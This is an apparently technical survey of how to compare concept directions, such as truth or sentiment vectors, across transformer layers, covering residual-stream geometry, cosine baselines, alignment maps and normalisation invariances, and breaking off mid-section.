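# Comparing Directions Across Transformer Layers: Shared Residual Coordinates or Learned Alignment Maps

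## Residual streams, concept directions and the comparison problem

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) by passing a vector for each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Many concepts appear as directions in these vectors, which are called activations. For example, at a suitable layer, a model's activations for true statements separate from those for false ones along a line. Activations for formal and informal prose also separate this way, more or less cleanly. Anyone with access to the activations can estimate such a direction at every layer. It is harder to determine whether the direction stays the same from one layer to the next, because the angle between two vectors is meaningful only if both use the same coordinates, and researchers disagree about whether two layers of a transformer do.

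### What a layer does to the vector

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update rule of the commonest transformer design as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

Here $h_l$ is the list of $d$ numbers that a token position holds on entering layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything the layer computes: an attention step, which brings in information from other token positions, and then a small feed-forward network. (Because of attention, $F_l$ strictly depends on the vectors at earlier positions too.) The skip connection passes $h_l$ on unchanged, and the layer adds its output to it. Unrolling the rule from layer $l$ to a later layer $m$ gives

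$$h_m = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{m-1} F_k(h_k),$$

so the later vector is the earlier one plus whatever the layers in between contributed.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. A layer "reads" from the stream by a linear projection and "writes" to it by addition. The stream's width $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by reading a component and writing its negative.

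Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalises it. The standard operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. A layer therefore responds mostly to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) note in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that this length generally grows exponentially with depth. A contribution of fixed size has less effect as the stream grows, which is one reason to compare directions by angle and ignore length.

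After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the $d$ numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The final coordinates can therefore be interpreted by how they affect each token's score, but the model has no built-in mapping from the coordinates at layer 10 to tokens.

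### Estimating a direction at one layer

The simplest estimate is a difference of class means. One collects examples with the concept and examples without it, records $h_l$ at a chosen token position for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_l = \mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-}.$$

Panickssery and colleagues did this with Llama 2, using multiple-choice questions. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the answer letter at the end, which matched a behaviour such as sycophancy in one prompt and its opposite in the other. They then used the averaged difference as a steering vector, adding it back into the stream while the model generated text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how well a single vector summarises the examples by taking the average cosine between each pair's own difference and the overall vector.

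The other common estimate is the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation as $w \cdot h_l + b$. Training, usually by logistic regression, picks the weights that best separate the two classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* why $w$ and $v_l$ can point in different directions even on clean data. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and an unrelated feature that varies freely in the dataset lies along another, not quite at right angles to the first. The difference of means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression gives a direction tilted away from it, which keeps the unrelated feature from affecting the score. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, the same correction changes the difference of means from $v_l$ to $\Sigma^{-1} v_l$.

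The tilt can be large. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the class means differ by $(1, 0)$ and the coordinates have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. Then $\Sigma^{-1} v_l$ points along $(1, -0.9)$, 42 degrees away from the difference of means, even though both directions come from the same data at the same layer. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the effect in image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space*. They planted concepts in the images so that the true direction was known. At every convolutional layer they tested, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, although the weights generally separated the classes better.

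A *displacement* is a vector added to an activation, and it describes how the activation changes when the concept is present. A *probe* is a vector whose inner product with an activation scores that activation for the concept. The two need separate names because a map that carries displacements forward to another layer does not carry probes in the same way.

Two displacements for the same behaviour at the same layer can point in different directions if they are computed from different examples. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports difference-of-means vectors for whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint in the prompt. One version used the model's own responses and the other used templated text. The cosine between the two was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. A comparison across layers has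 to hold the recipe and the examples fixed, or differences like these will look like an effect of depth.

### Cosine similarity and its baselines

The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(v, v') = \frac{v \cdot v'}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert v' \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Some studies take the absolute value, in which case a complete reversal registers as no change.

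The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we take one unit vector as the first coordinate axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. At a width of 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above chance.

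Comparing a cosine with the values expected between random vectors is a weak test, because directions for real concepts are not random. Among the 1,036 concept vectors in *From Stories to Features* (2026), the vector for warmth versus coldness has a median cosine of 0.163 with the others. A cosine that would be very unlikely between random vectors can therefore be ordinary between two different concepts at the same layer.

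The cosine between two estimates of the same direction also has a ceiling slightly below 1, because finite samples make each estimate noisy. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, puts the cosine expected from estimation noise alone at 0.970. With numbers like these, a cosine of 0.3 between layers is too high to be chance and much too low to be noise around a fixed direction.

### Three explanations for one number

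Suppose a concept has direction $v$ at layer 10 and $v'$ at layer 20, both estimated by the same method from the same examples, and their cosine is 0.3. If both directions came from the same layer, this value would be easy to interpret. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes cosines well below 1 between probe directions in one layer to mean that the directions are genuinely different. Across layers, a cosine of 0.3 has at least three possible explanations.

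The model may encode the concept differently by layer 20. Marks and Tegmark give a plausible example from LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separate along one axis, and their negated versions separate along the same axis with the sign flipped. In later layers, both sets separate in the same direction. They suggest that a feature such as "close association" (Beijing goes with China, whether or not the sentence contains a "not") can stand in for truth where the model has not yet formed the more general concept. If so, a "truth direction" from an early layer and one from a late layer represent different features.

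Alternatively, layers may use different coordinates for the same content. All directions would then rotate together from layer to layer, preserving the angles between concepts within a layer but not the angles between layers. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) interpret their results this way in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, writing that "the frame rotates". They built steering vectors for risk-taking in four open-weight models. The absolute cosine between versions of the same vector was about 0.5 at two layers apart and close to the random level at eight, but the pattern of similarities among different vectors within a layer held at every depth. This interpretation poorly fits one of their constructions, a vector averaged over responses the model wrote in a risk-seeking persona. That vector kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to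 16 layers, so a rotation of the whole frame would have had to leave its direction partly unchanged.

The remaining possibility is that layers 10 to 19 simply added to what was there. Averaging the unrolled update rule over each class and subtracting gives, exactly,

$$v' = v + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two classes in what the intervening layers wrote. If $\Delta$ is at right angles to $v$ and a little over three times as long, the cosine between $v$ and $v'$ comes out at 0.3. Nothing has rotated here and nothing has gone missing. The two classes still differ along $v$ by precisely the amount they did at layer 10. The inner product $v \cdot v'$ would show this, but cosine divides by the new, greater length and hides it.

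Researchers have therefore described the same kind of observation in quite different ways. Henry compared a concept's directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers where the concept separates most strongly. The mean cosine across 493 concept-model pairs was 0.285, and Henry describes the direction as rotating while the model assembles the concept. Panickssery and colleagues found that similarity fell with distance between layers, more slowly in the second half of the network, and proposed that the representation converges once the model has extracted the abstract concept. Kocielnik and colleagues instead describe the coordinate frame as moving. Cosine similarity between layers cannot distinguish these accounts without some assumption about coordinates.

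### The logit lens and the four choices of map

The first widely used tool to make such an assumption for every layer at once was the logit lens. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the state of GPT-2 at an intermediate layer and decoded it as if it were the last one:

$$\text{scores}_l = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l).$$

This amounts to deleting the contributions of all later layers from the sum. In some very early layers the decoded tokens were gibberish, but by the middle of the network they were usually a sensible guess at the next word, which later layers refined. nostalgebraist pointed out that the lens would fail on a hypothetical network with the same outputs in which each layer first rotates its input arbitrarily. nostalgebraist's explanation is that the skip connection tends to keep the layers in one basis.

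The logit lens worked less well on other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, in more than half the layers, the top-ranked token was often the *input* token instead of a prediction of the next one. Belrose and colleagues attribute this partly to representational drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. They replace direct decoding with the tuned lens, which learns a map for each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes the logit lens as assuming the same coordinates in all layers.

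For concept directions, the choice is which matrix $M$ to apply to $v$ before taking the cosine with $v'$. There are four main options.

- Direct comparison applies no map, which is the same as taking $M$ to be the identity.
- A Procrustes map is the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that best carries layer-10 activations onto layer-20 activations for the same tokens, and it preserves all lengths and angles.
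- A regression map is the unrestricted linear or affine map that best predicts the layer-20 activations from the layer-10 ones, so it may stretch some directions and flatten others.
- An output-defined map carries both vectors to the final layer and compares them there, using either the tuned lens's learned maps or the Jacobian lens, which averages the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the earlier one.

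A more flexible alignment map can compensate for more of the difference between two layers. This helps when the layers differ only in their coordinates, but if the model has changed how it encodes the concept, the map may hide that change too.

### What depends on the answer

Someone who wants to steer a model or monitor it for deception has to decide how many vectors to estimate and which layers to use them at. If the direction is stable in shared coordinates, one vector can work across a range of layers. If only the coordinates change, a map fitted on ordinary unlabelled text can translate the vector from one layer to another. If the concept changes, each layer needs its own labelled examples, and monitors at layers 10 and 20 detect different things.

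A steering vector found at one layer sometimes works at others. Panickssery and colleagues added a vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat at other layers, and it still steered the model. Its effect was stronger at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but dropped steeply around layer 17. They concluded that the direction represents the behaviour generally and is not specific to one layer. However, successful steering is a looser criterion than high cosine similarity, because a vector can shift the output as intended while only partly overlapping with the direction that the same method would find at the new layer.

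Researchers commonly avoid the issue by picking one layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes the usual method as sweeping the layers, finding where the classes separate best, and taking the direction from that layer. But the best layer can differ widely between closely related tasks. The chain-of-thought study chose the layer with the best probe score on test data, and its vectors for two kinds of hint in Gemma-3 12B came from layers 15 and 41. Their direct cosine was 0.82, which suggests a single direction that holds over 26 layers, if the two layers share coordinates. Kocielnik and colleagues think layers do not share coordinates, so they compute cosines within each layer and then average them. Averaging each vector over the layers first would have changed their similarity figures by a factor of about eight.

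## What the skip connection guarantees about shared coordinates

The usual argument for direct comparison relies on the residual update, which adds a layer's output to its input entry by entry. This addition makes sense only if both vectors use the same coordinates. Their sum is the next layer's input, so the same reasoning applies at every later layer. Layers 10 and 20 therefore use the same coordinates, and a cosine between directions from the two layers means what it would mean within one layer.

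Most of this is right, but people often run together three claims about the residual stream:

- The layers share their axes, so coordinate 17 at layer 10 is also coordinate 17 at layer 20.
- A vector that one layer writes persists until a later layer overwrites it.
- The model encodes a given concept along the same direction at every layer.

The skip connection guarantees that layers share the same axes. Information written by earlier layers persists by default, though later layers can override it. Whether a direction is stable across layers depends on whether its encoding stays fixed, which the skip connection does not guarantee.

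### Why each layer cannot have its own basis

Suppose we re-express the activations at every layer in new coordinates, $h'_l = M_l h_l$, where each $M_l$ is an invertible matrix, and adjust the weights so that the model's outputs stay the same. If we could choose every $M_l$ freely, cosines between layers would be meaningless, because one choice would align $v'$ with $v$ and another would make them orthogonal.

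Substituting into the update rule gives

$$h'_{l+1} = M_{l+1} M_l^{-1}\, h'_l + M_{l+1} F_l(M_l^{-1} h'_l).$$

Leaving normalisation aside for now, the weights of $F_l$ can absorb the change of basis in the second term. The matrices that read from the stream absorb $M_l^{-1}$, and the matrix that writes to it absorbs $M_{l+1}$. The first term is the skip path, which has no weights to adjust. It passes $h'_l$ on unchanged only if $M_{l+1} M_l^{-1}$ is the identity, which means $M_{l+1} = M_l$. This holds at every layer, so a plain residual network permits only one change of basis for the whole stack.

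In a network without skip connections, only the second term would exist, and every layer could have its own basis. A residual network can still rotate its whole stream by $R$, but a layer has to add $(R - I)h_l$ to $h_l$ to do so. This changes the activations themselves, and a direct cosine correctly reflects that change. If "the frame rotates" with depth, as Kocielnik and colleagues put it, the rotation must come from the updates that layers add to the stream.

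Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) had to account for the skip path when compressing models in *SliceGPT*. Their method deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, which does the least damage when the unimportant directions of the stream line up with coordinate axes. They prove that applying one orthogonal matrix $Q$ throughout a network leaves its output unchanged, and had planned to compute a single $Q$ from the activations. But the signals at different blocks "were not aligned", so they gave each block its own matrix $Q_l$, built from the principal components of the activations there.

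They then had to insert $Q_l^\top Q_{l+1}$ into every skip connection to keep the model's output the same. (Their vectors are rows, so this matrix is the transpose of $M_{l+1} M_l^{-1}$.) They could merge the other rotations into existing weights, but a skip connection has no weights, so this matrix requires an extra $d \times d$ multiplication at each block. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at 4-bit precision, uses one rotation for the whole network, so it doesn't need this multiplication.

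"Not aligned" here refers to the directions in which the activations vary most, which drift with depth. The original blocks still share their coordinates, but the rotated ones do not, which is why Ashkboos and colleagues needed the extra matrix.

### Normalisation and the meaning of angles

Shared axes are not quite enough to justify a cosine, because so far $M$ can be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions more than others. For example, the cosine between $v = (1, 0)$ and $v' = (1, 1)$ is 0.71. If $M$ stretches the second coordinate tenfold at both layers, the vectors become $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 10)$, and the cosine falls to 0.10. If the network worked equally well in either set of coordinates, we could learn nothing about the model from either cosine.

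Normalisation removes this freedom. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove it for RMSNorm, the variant of LayerNorm in many current models, which rescales a vector to a fixed length without subtracting its mean:

$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\, \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

A reading matrix can compensate for $M$ only if some fixed matrix $T$ satisfies $n(Mh) = T\,n(h)$ for every $h$. Writing this out and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ gives

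$$M^{-1} T h = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert M h \rVert}\, h.$$

So $M^{-1}T$ sends every vector to a multiple of itself. A linear map can do that only if the multiple is the same for all vectors, so $\lVert Mh \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ is constant. $M$ is therefore a rotation (possibly with a reflection) times a constant, and it preserves angles. Because the skip connections require the same $M$ at every layer, a single normalised read anywhere in the network imposes this restriction everywhere.

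The restriction also matters for comparing probes. Under a change of basis $M$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Mv$, but a probe $w$ must become $M^{-\top}w$ for its scores to stay the same. These transformations are different in general, but when $M$ is a scaled rotation they differ only by a constant factor, so cosines between probes are as well defined as cosines between displacements.

*DOTResize* (2025), another compression method, uses a more general matrix. An arbitrary invertible matrix does not pass through RMSNorm, so the method factors it into an orthogonal part, which does pass through, and a remainder, which is routed around the normalisation.

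LayerNorm differs slightly because it subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Murphy and Brostow show that the permitted matrices are $cQ + \mathbf{1}a^\top$, where $Q$ is a rotation that leaves the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$ in place and $a$ is arbitrary. The extra term adds the same constant to every entry, and every layer subtracts it before reading. But a displacement can still contain such a constant, which changes its cosines, so in a LayerNorm model it is safer to subtract from each displacement the mean of its entries before comparing them.

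These results rely on folding the learned rescaling in each normalisation step into the next matrix. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, leaves the rescaling in place and identifies which coordinate changes still preserve the model's outputs. With RMSNorm, the coordinates can be reordered and their signs flipped independently, while LayerNorm allows reordering but only lets the signs be flipped all together. Across seven architectures, random permitted changes moved the models' output scores by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by up to 105.8. The choice of convention doesn't matter for cosines, because reordering and sign flips also preserve angles.

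One formula in Murphy and Brostow's paper seems to contradict the derivation above. They write that one can apply any invertible $M$ at layer $l$ and absorb $M^{-1}$ into the subsequent blocks without changing the network's function. The statement holds if we treat everything after layer $l$ as a single function $g$, since $g(h) = g(M^{-1} M h)$. But that function includes the skip path out of layer $l$, so the next step becomes

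$$h_{l+1} = M^{-1} h'_l + F_l(M^{-1} h'_l),$$

and $M^{-1}$ now sits on the skip path, where a plain residual network has no matrix. Keeping the new coordinates all the way up only moves the problem to the skip path *into* layer $l$, which then needs an $M$. Murphy and Brostow use the formula to work out how their vectors transform when one layer is viewed in isolation. It does not give each layer a free choice of coordinates, and their own appendix refers to "one shared residual basis".

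### Privileged coordinates

Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large trained transformers with values up to 20 times those of any other coordinate. This is unexpected if every rotation of the stream gives an equally good network, because then no coordinate should be special, and a large feature should spread over all $d$ coordinates with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause using a 200-million-parameter model with a stream 1,280 wide.

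In a typical layer of that model, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. As a more general test, they computed the kurtosis of each activation's entries, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if features point in random directions. The measured values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the activations. They then rotated the model itself, multiplying its weight matrices by a random rotation or its transpose, and the loss stayed very close to its baseline of 3.02 nats. The model's function does not depend on the basis, so something in training must favour particular coordinates.

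They thought the most likely cause was Adam, the standard optimiser, which normalises each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training with plain stochastic gradient descent, and the privileged basis disappeared.

Directions can still be compared between layers. A privileged basis means that training favors one rotation $Q$ out of the many that the function allows, but the cosine between $v$ and $v'$ is the same under all of them. The finding does matter for interpreting a single coordinate, such as coordinate 17. It also has a practical consequence for cosines, because a few outlier coordinates can dominate them. For example, adding one coordinate with value 1 to each of two orthogonal unit displacements raises their cosine from 0 to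 0.5.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained a model in which every read from the stream and every write to it went through its own fixed random rotation. The model performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, even though each layer computed in a basis unrelated to any other layer's. The rotations sat between the layers and the stream and did not alter the skip path, so displacements in that model's stream are as comparable across depth as in any other.

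### Persistence, and why it does not fix the encoding

Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained blocks of ten models with random ones and found that the average derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at an earlier layer was close to the identity matrix. A vector added partway through the model therefore reached the final layer nearly unchanged.

Some components in trained models seem to erase what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, perhaps because the stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out that a feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have therefore had a chance to write to the stream, and as many again have yet to read from it. The evidence for erasure is only suggestive. Some neurons have output weights that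 point almost opposite to their input weights, but Elhage and colleagues did not establish how much information such components delete.

Even if an activation shift persisted perfectly across layers, that would not determine how later layers encode the concept. Let $v$ and $u$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and suppose a concept shifts the activation by $v$ at layer 10. If layer 15 reads the component along $v$ and writes twice that amount along $u$, the displacement at layer 20 is $v + 2u$, and later layers may read the concept entirely from $u$. If layer 15 also subtracts the component along $v$, the displacement becomes $2u$, and its cosine with $v$ drops from 0.45 to zero. Both cases are normal in a plain residual network with one set of axes.

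A model also has separate directions for each token as an input (its row of the embedding matrix) and as a prediction (its row of the unembedding matrix). Elhage and colleagues ran a joint principal component analysis on the two matrices and found some dimensions that both use and others that only one uses. They warn against expecting the unembedding to invert the embedding. "Paris" as the current word and "Paris" as the predicted next word are vectors in the same coordinates, but they need not have the same direction.

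### The objection from the tuned lens

Some interpretability researchers argue from the tuned lens that the stream undergoes linear transformations between layers, so that vectors from distant layers are not directly comparable. If so, the problem would reach beyond concept directions. Elhage and colleagues describe how strongly a later layer reads what an earlier one writes by multiplying their weights together,

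$$W_{\text{in}}^{(m)}\, W_{\text{out}}^{(l)},$$

and call the product virtual weights. With different coordinates at $l$ and $m$, the product would be meaningless without a map in the middle.

The one change of basis that the network permits leaves the product unchanged, since $W_{\text{in}}^{(m)} M^{-1} M\, W_{\text{out}}^{(l)} = W_{\text{in}}^{(m)} W_{\text{out}}^{(l)}$. This resolves the objection as far as coordinates go. A tuned-lens translator differs from the identity for another reason. It is trained to predict the model's final output from $h_l$, so it must account for what the remaining layers will add. If those layers on average contribute something close to $B h_l$, a good translator will be close to $I + B$. The $B$ term comes from the layers' computation, and the skip path from one layer's write to another's read is still the identity.

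But the objection is right that weight products cover only the direct path. Layers in between also read the vector and write in response, and these indirect effects can be larger. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) gives the example of a feed-forward network whose output influences the prediction through an attention head in a later layer. To interpret that output, one has to multiply it by the head's matrices before applying the unembedding. Applying the unembedding directly picks up a side effect and produces an "illusory" interpretation. A virtual weight therefore describes the direct connection exactly, up to the scaling from normalisation, but may be a poor guide to the total effect.

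### Architectures without a plain skip path

Everything so far assumes that the model normalises a *copy* of the stream on the way into each layer, an arrangement called pre-norm. The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm: it normalised the sum itself,

$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l + F_l(h_l)),$$

so the skip path runs through every normalisation step. Without learned rescaling, RMSNorm in this position would only change the vector's length, and the proof in *SliceGPT* that a network tolerates one global rotation steps through exactly this form. The rescaling is what causes trouble. In a pre-norm model, the next reading matrix can absorb it, but here the rescaled vector also continues along the stream. Suppose each of 20 normalisation steps multiplies one coordinate by 0.9 relative to another. A displacement that starts at 45 degrees between the two axes ends up 38 degrees away from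 where it began, without any layer having written anything. Since the factors are in the weights, a researcher can divide them out before taking the cosine.

Hyper-connections change the skip path more thoroughly. The model keeps $n$ parallel streams for each token, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and mixes them at every layer. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, give the update as

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top F_l(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l).$$

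$H^{\text{pre}}_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $H^{\text{post}}_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H^{\text{res}}_l$ mixes the streams. In a 27-billion-parameter model with unrestricted mixing, Xie and colleagues found that the product of these mixing matrices over many layers could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000. To remedy this, they make $H^{\text{res}}_l$ doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1.

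The mixing matrix acts on streams and leaves the $d$ feature coordinates alone. Coordinate 17 of one stream mixes only with coordinate 17 of the others, so the layers still share their axes. What becomes unclear is which vector to compare, because a displacement now has $n$ rows. With doubly stochastic mixing there is a natural candidate. Columns that sum to 1 leave the average over streams unchanged, so the average $\bar h_l$ obeys

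$$\bar h_{l+1} = \bar h_l + \beta_l F_l(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l),$$

where $\beta_l$ is the mean of the entries of $H^{\text{post}}_l$. This is a residual update of the ordinary kind, and direct comparison of averages is as justified as in a single-stream model. The catch is that layers read a weighted combination of the streams, which may differ from the average.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released family of models that uses the constrained version. Sebastian Raschka notes that these models keep four vectors per token, each 7,168 entries wide in the Pro model and 4,096 in Flash. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. In practice, the difference from a single stream may be smaller than the equations suggest. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that the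 mixing matrices models learn under the doubly stochastic constraint degenerate towards the identity, which would leave several ordinary streams running side by side.

Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi Team, abandon the running sum. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the input to layer $l$ is a weighted mix of the token embedding and all earlier outputs,

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i,$$

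where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive, sum to 1 and vary by layer and token. The axes are still common to all layers, because outputs from different depths have to add up in the same input. Persistence is gone, however. A layer can give an earlier output almost no weight and the next layer can give it a great deal.

Cosines between layer inputs can then fall even if what the model has stored doesn't change. Suppose two classes differ along one direction in the output of layer 3 and, by the same amount, along an orthogonal direction in the output of layer 7. If layer 10 weights the layer-3 output nine times as heavily as the layer-7 output, and layer 11 does the reverse, the cosine between the class differences in their inputs is 0.22, ignoring layer 10's own output.

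*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model that compromises between the two designs. The model adds layer outputs together within blocks of four transformer layers, and each layer's input is a weighted mix of the completed blocks and the current partial sum. Within a block, the partial sum behaves like a short residual stream, but a layer's input can change direction whenever the mixing weights change.

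## Comparing directions across layers without a map

The direct comparison is the cosine between displacements estimated at two layers from the same examples and token position. The cosine is well defined because the layers of a plain residual network share their axes. But it depends on everything the two vectors contain, and a transformer's activations change with depth in ways that have little to do with any particular concept.

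### Mean offset and growing norm

At each layer, the activations scatter around an average that can lie far from zero. One input's activation at layer $l$ is $h_l = m_l + x_l$, where $m_l$ is the layer's average over all inputs and $x_l$ is the part specific to this input. Belrose and colleagues point out that layers may learn to output vectors with a large average, which the rest of the network uses as a constant bias. Suppose $m_l$ has length 3 and is the same at two layers, while the input-specific parts have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other and to the average. The cosine between the two activations is 0.9, even though the cosine between their input-specific parts is 0.

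In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) subtracted each layer's mean before computing cosine similarities between activations of the same image at different layers of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. They also computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs at one layer with the pattern at another. Rotating either layer leaves CKA unchanged, so CKA would stay high if a rotation were lowering the cosines. But the two measures followed the same trend, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that skip connections leave little or no rotation between layers.

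The cosines were often low, however. In the version trained on ImageNet, similarity fell quickly even between neighbouring layers, and activations from layers far apart were almost orthogonal. If layers mostly add new content, we would expect low cosines with little rotation. This evidence comes from a small image model and concerns whole activations, so it only suggests what might hold for concept directions in language models.

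A difference of class means removes the offset exactly, because $m_l$ appears in both averages:

$$(m_l + \bar{x}_l^{+}) - (m_l + \bar{x}_l^{-}) = \bar{x}_l^{+} - \bar{x}_l^{-}.$$

This works only if both classes have the same offset. If the positive examples end in a full stop and the negative ones in a question mark, the difference also reflects how the model processes those two tokens.

Cosine does not depend on length, so growth of the norm with depth also has no effect if it scales all activations at a layer equally. A difference in norm between the two classes can distort the comparison, however. Suppose the offset has length 50 and the positive examples are 2% longer on average. The difference of means then includes a component of length 1 along the offset, which may be as large as the concept's own displacement. If the offset points the same way at both layers, this component gives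 a cosine of 0.5 between two concept displacements of length 1 that are orthogonal to each other and to the offset. Scaling every activation to a fixed length before averaging removes most of this effect, and is close to what RMSNorm does to the residual stream before a layer processes it.

### Outlier dimensions and covariance drift in Pythia 12B

The covariance matrix of a layer's activations records how much each coordinate varies across inputs and which coordinates vary together. Belrose and colleagues computed it at every layer of Pythia 12B, an open language model, and compared layers $l$ and $m$ with a matrix version of the cosine,

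$$\frac{\langle \Sigma_l, \Sigma_m \rangle_F}{\lVert \Sigma_l \rVert_F \, \lVert \Sigma_m \rVert_F},$$

where $\langle \cdot,\cdot \rangle_F$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the norms keeps overall growth from affecting the result.

They found that layer 4 introduces two dimensions with so much variance that they dominate the covariance. With those two removed, the layers' covariance matrices became gradually less similar the further apart the layers were. They also report that the covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of the layers before it.

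Two outlier coordinates can largely determine the measured similarity between layers. As a hypothetical example, suppose the residual stream has 5,120 coordinates, as in Pythia 12B, and each varies independently with variance 1. If a second layer is the same except that two coordinates are scaled up to variance 1,000, the similarity between the layers is only about 0.07, even though the other 5,118 coordinates are unchanged. If two layers share these outliers, their similarity is above 0.99, even when their other coordinates vary in entirely different ways.

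Taking a difference of class means cancels the constant part of an outlier dimension, but its variation cancels only on average. With a variance of 1,000 and 250 unpaired examples per class, the sampling error on that one coordinate has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which can be comparable to the length of the concept's displacement. Since the examples are the same at both layers and the skip connection carries the outlier's value forward, the error is similar at both layers and raises the cosine between them. The simplest check is to recompute the cosine without the outlier dimensions and see whether it changes.

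The smooth drift that remains does not require a change of coordinates. If $s$ is the sum of what layers $l$ to $m-1$ write, so that $h_m = h_l + s$, then

$$\Sigma_m = \Sigma_l + \mathrm{Cov}(s) + \mathrm{Cov}(h_l, s) + \mathrm{Cov}(s, h_l).$$

Anything the layers write that varies between inputs will change the covariance.

This drift affects a displacement only through sampling error, because the difference of means does not depend on the covariance. It affects a probe more, because the probe's direction is roughly $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which tilts away from features that correlate with the concept's direction. Suppose the displacement is $(1, 0)$ at both layers, but the within-class correlation between the two coordinates goes from 0.9 to −0.9. The probe then turns 84 degrees, from $(1, -0.9)$ to $(1, 0.9)$. A low cosine between probes from different layers may therefore reflect a change in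 the features around the concept rather than in the concept's own displacement.

| Disturbance | Raw activations | Differences of class means | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | Can dominate the cosine | Cancels if both classes share it | The bias term absorbs it |
| Growth of the norm | Cancels | Cancels unless one class has longer activations | Cancels |
| Outlier dimensions | Can dominate the cosine | Constant part cancels, sampling error remains | Training usually gives them little weight |
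| Covariance drift | Changes the cosine | Enters only through sampling error | Turns the probe |

### Measurements in 29 models

Henry reports the largest set of raw cosines for concept directions. The August 2026 revision covers 17 concepts, including formality, sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept has about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not. The displacement at each layer is the difference between the two class means at the final token.

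To choose which layers to compare, Henry first scores how well the classes separate at each layer, dividing the distance between the class means by the typical spread within a class:

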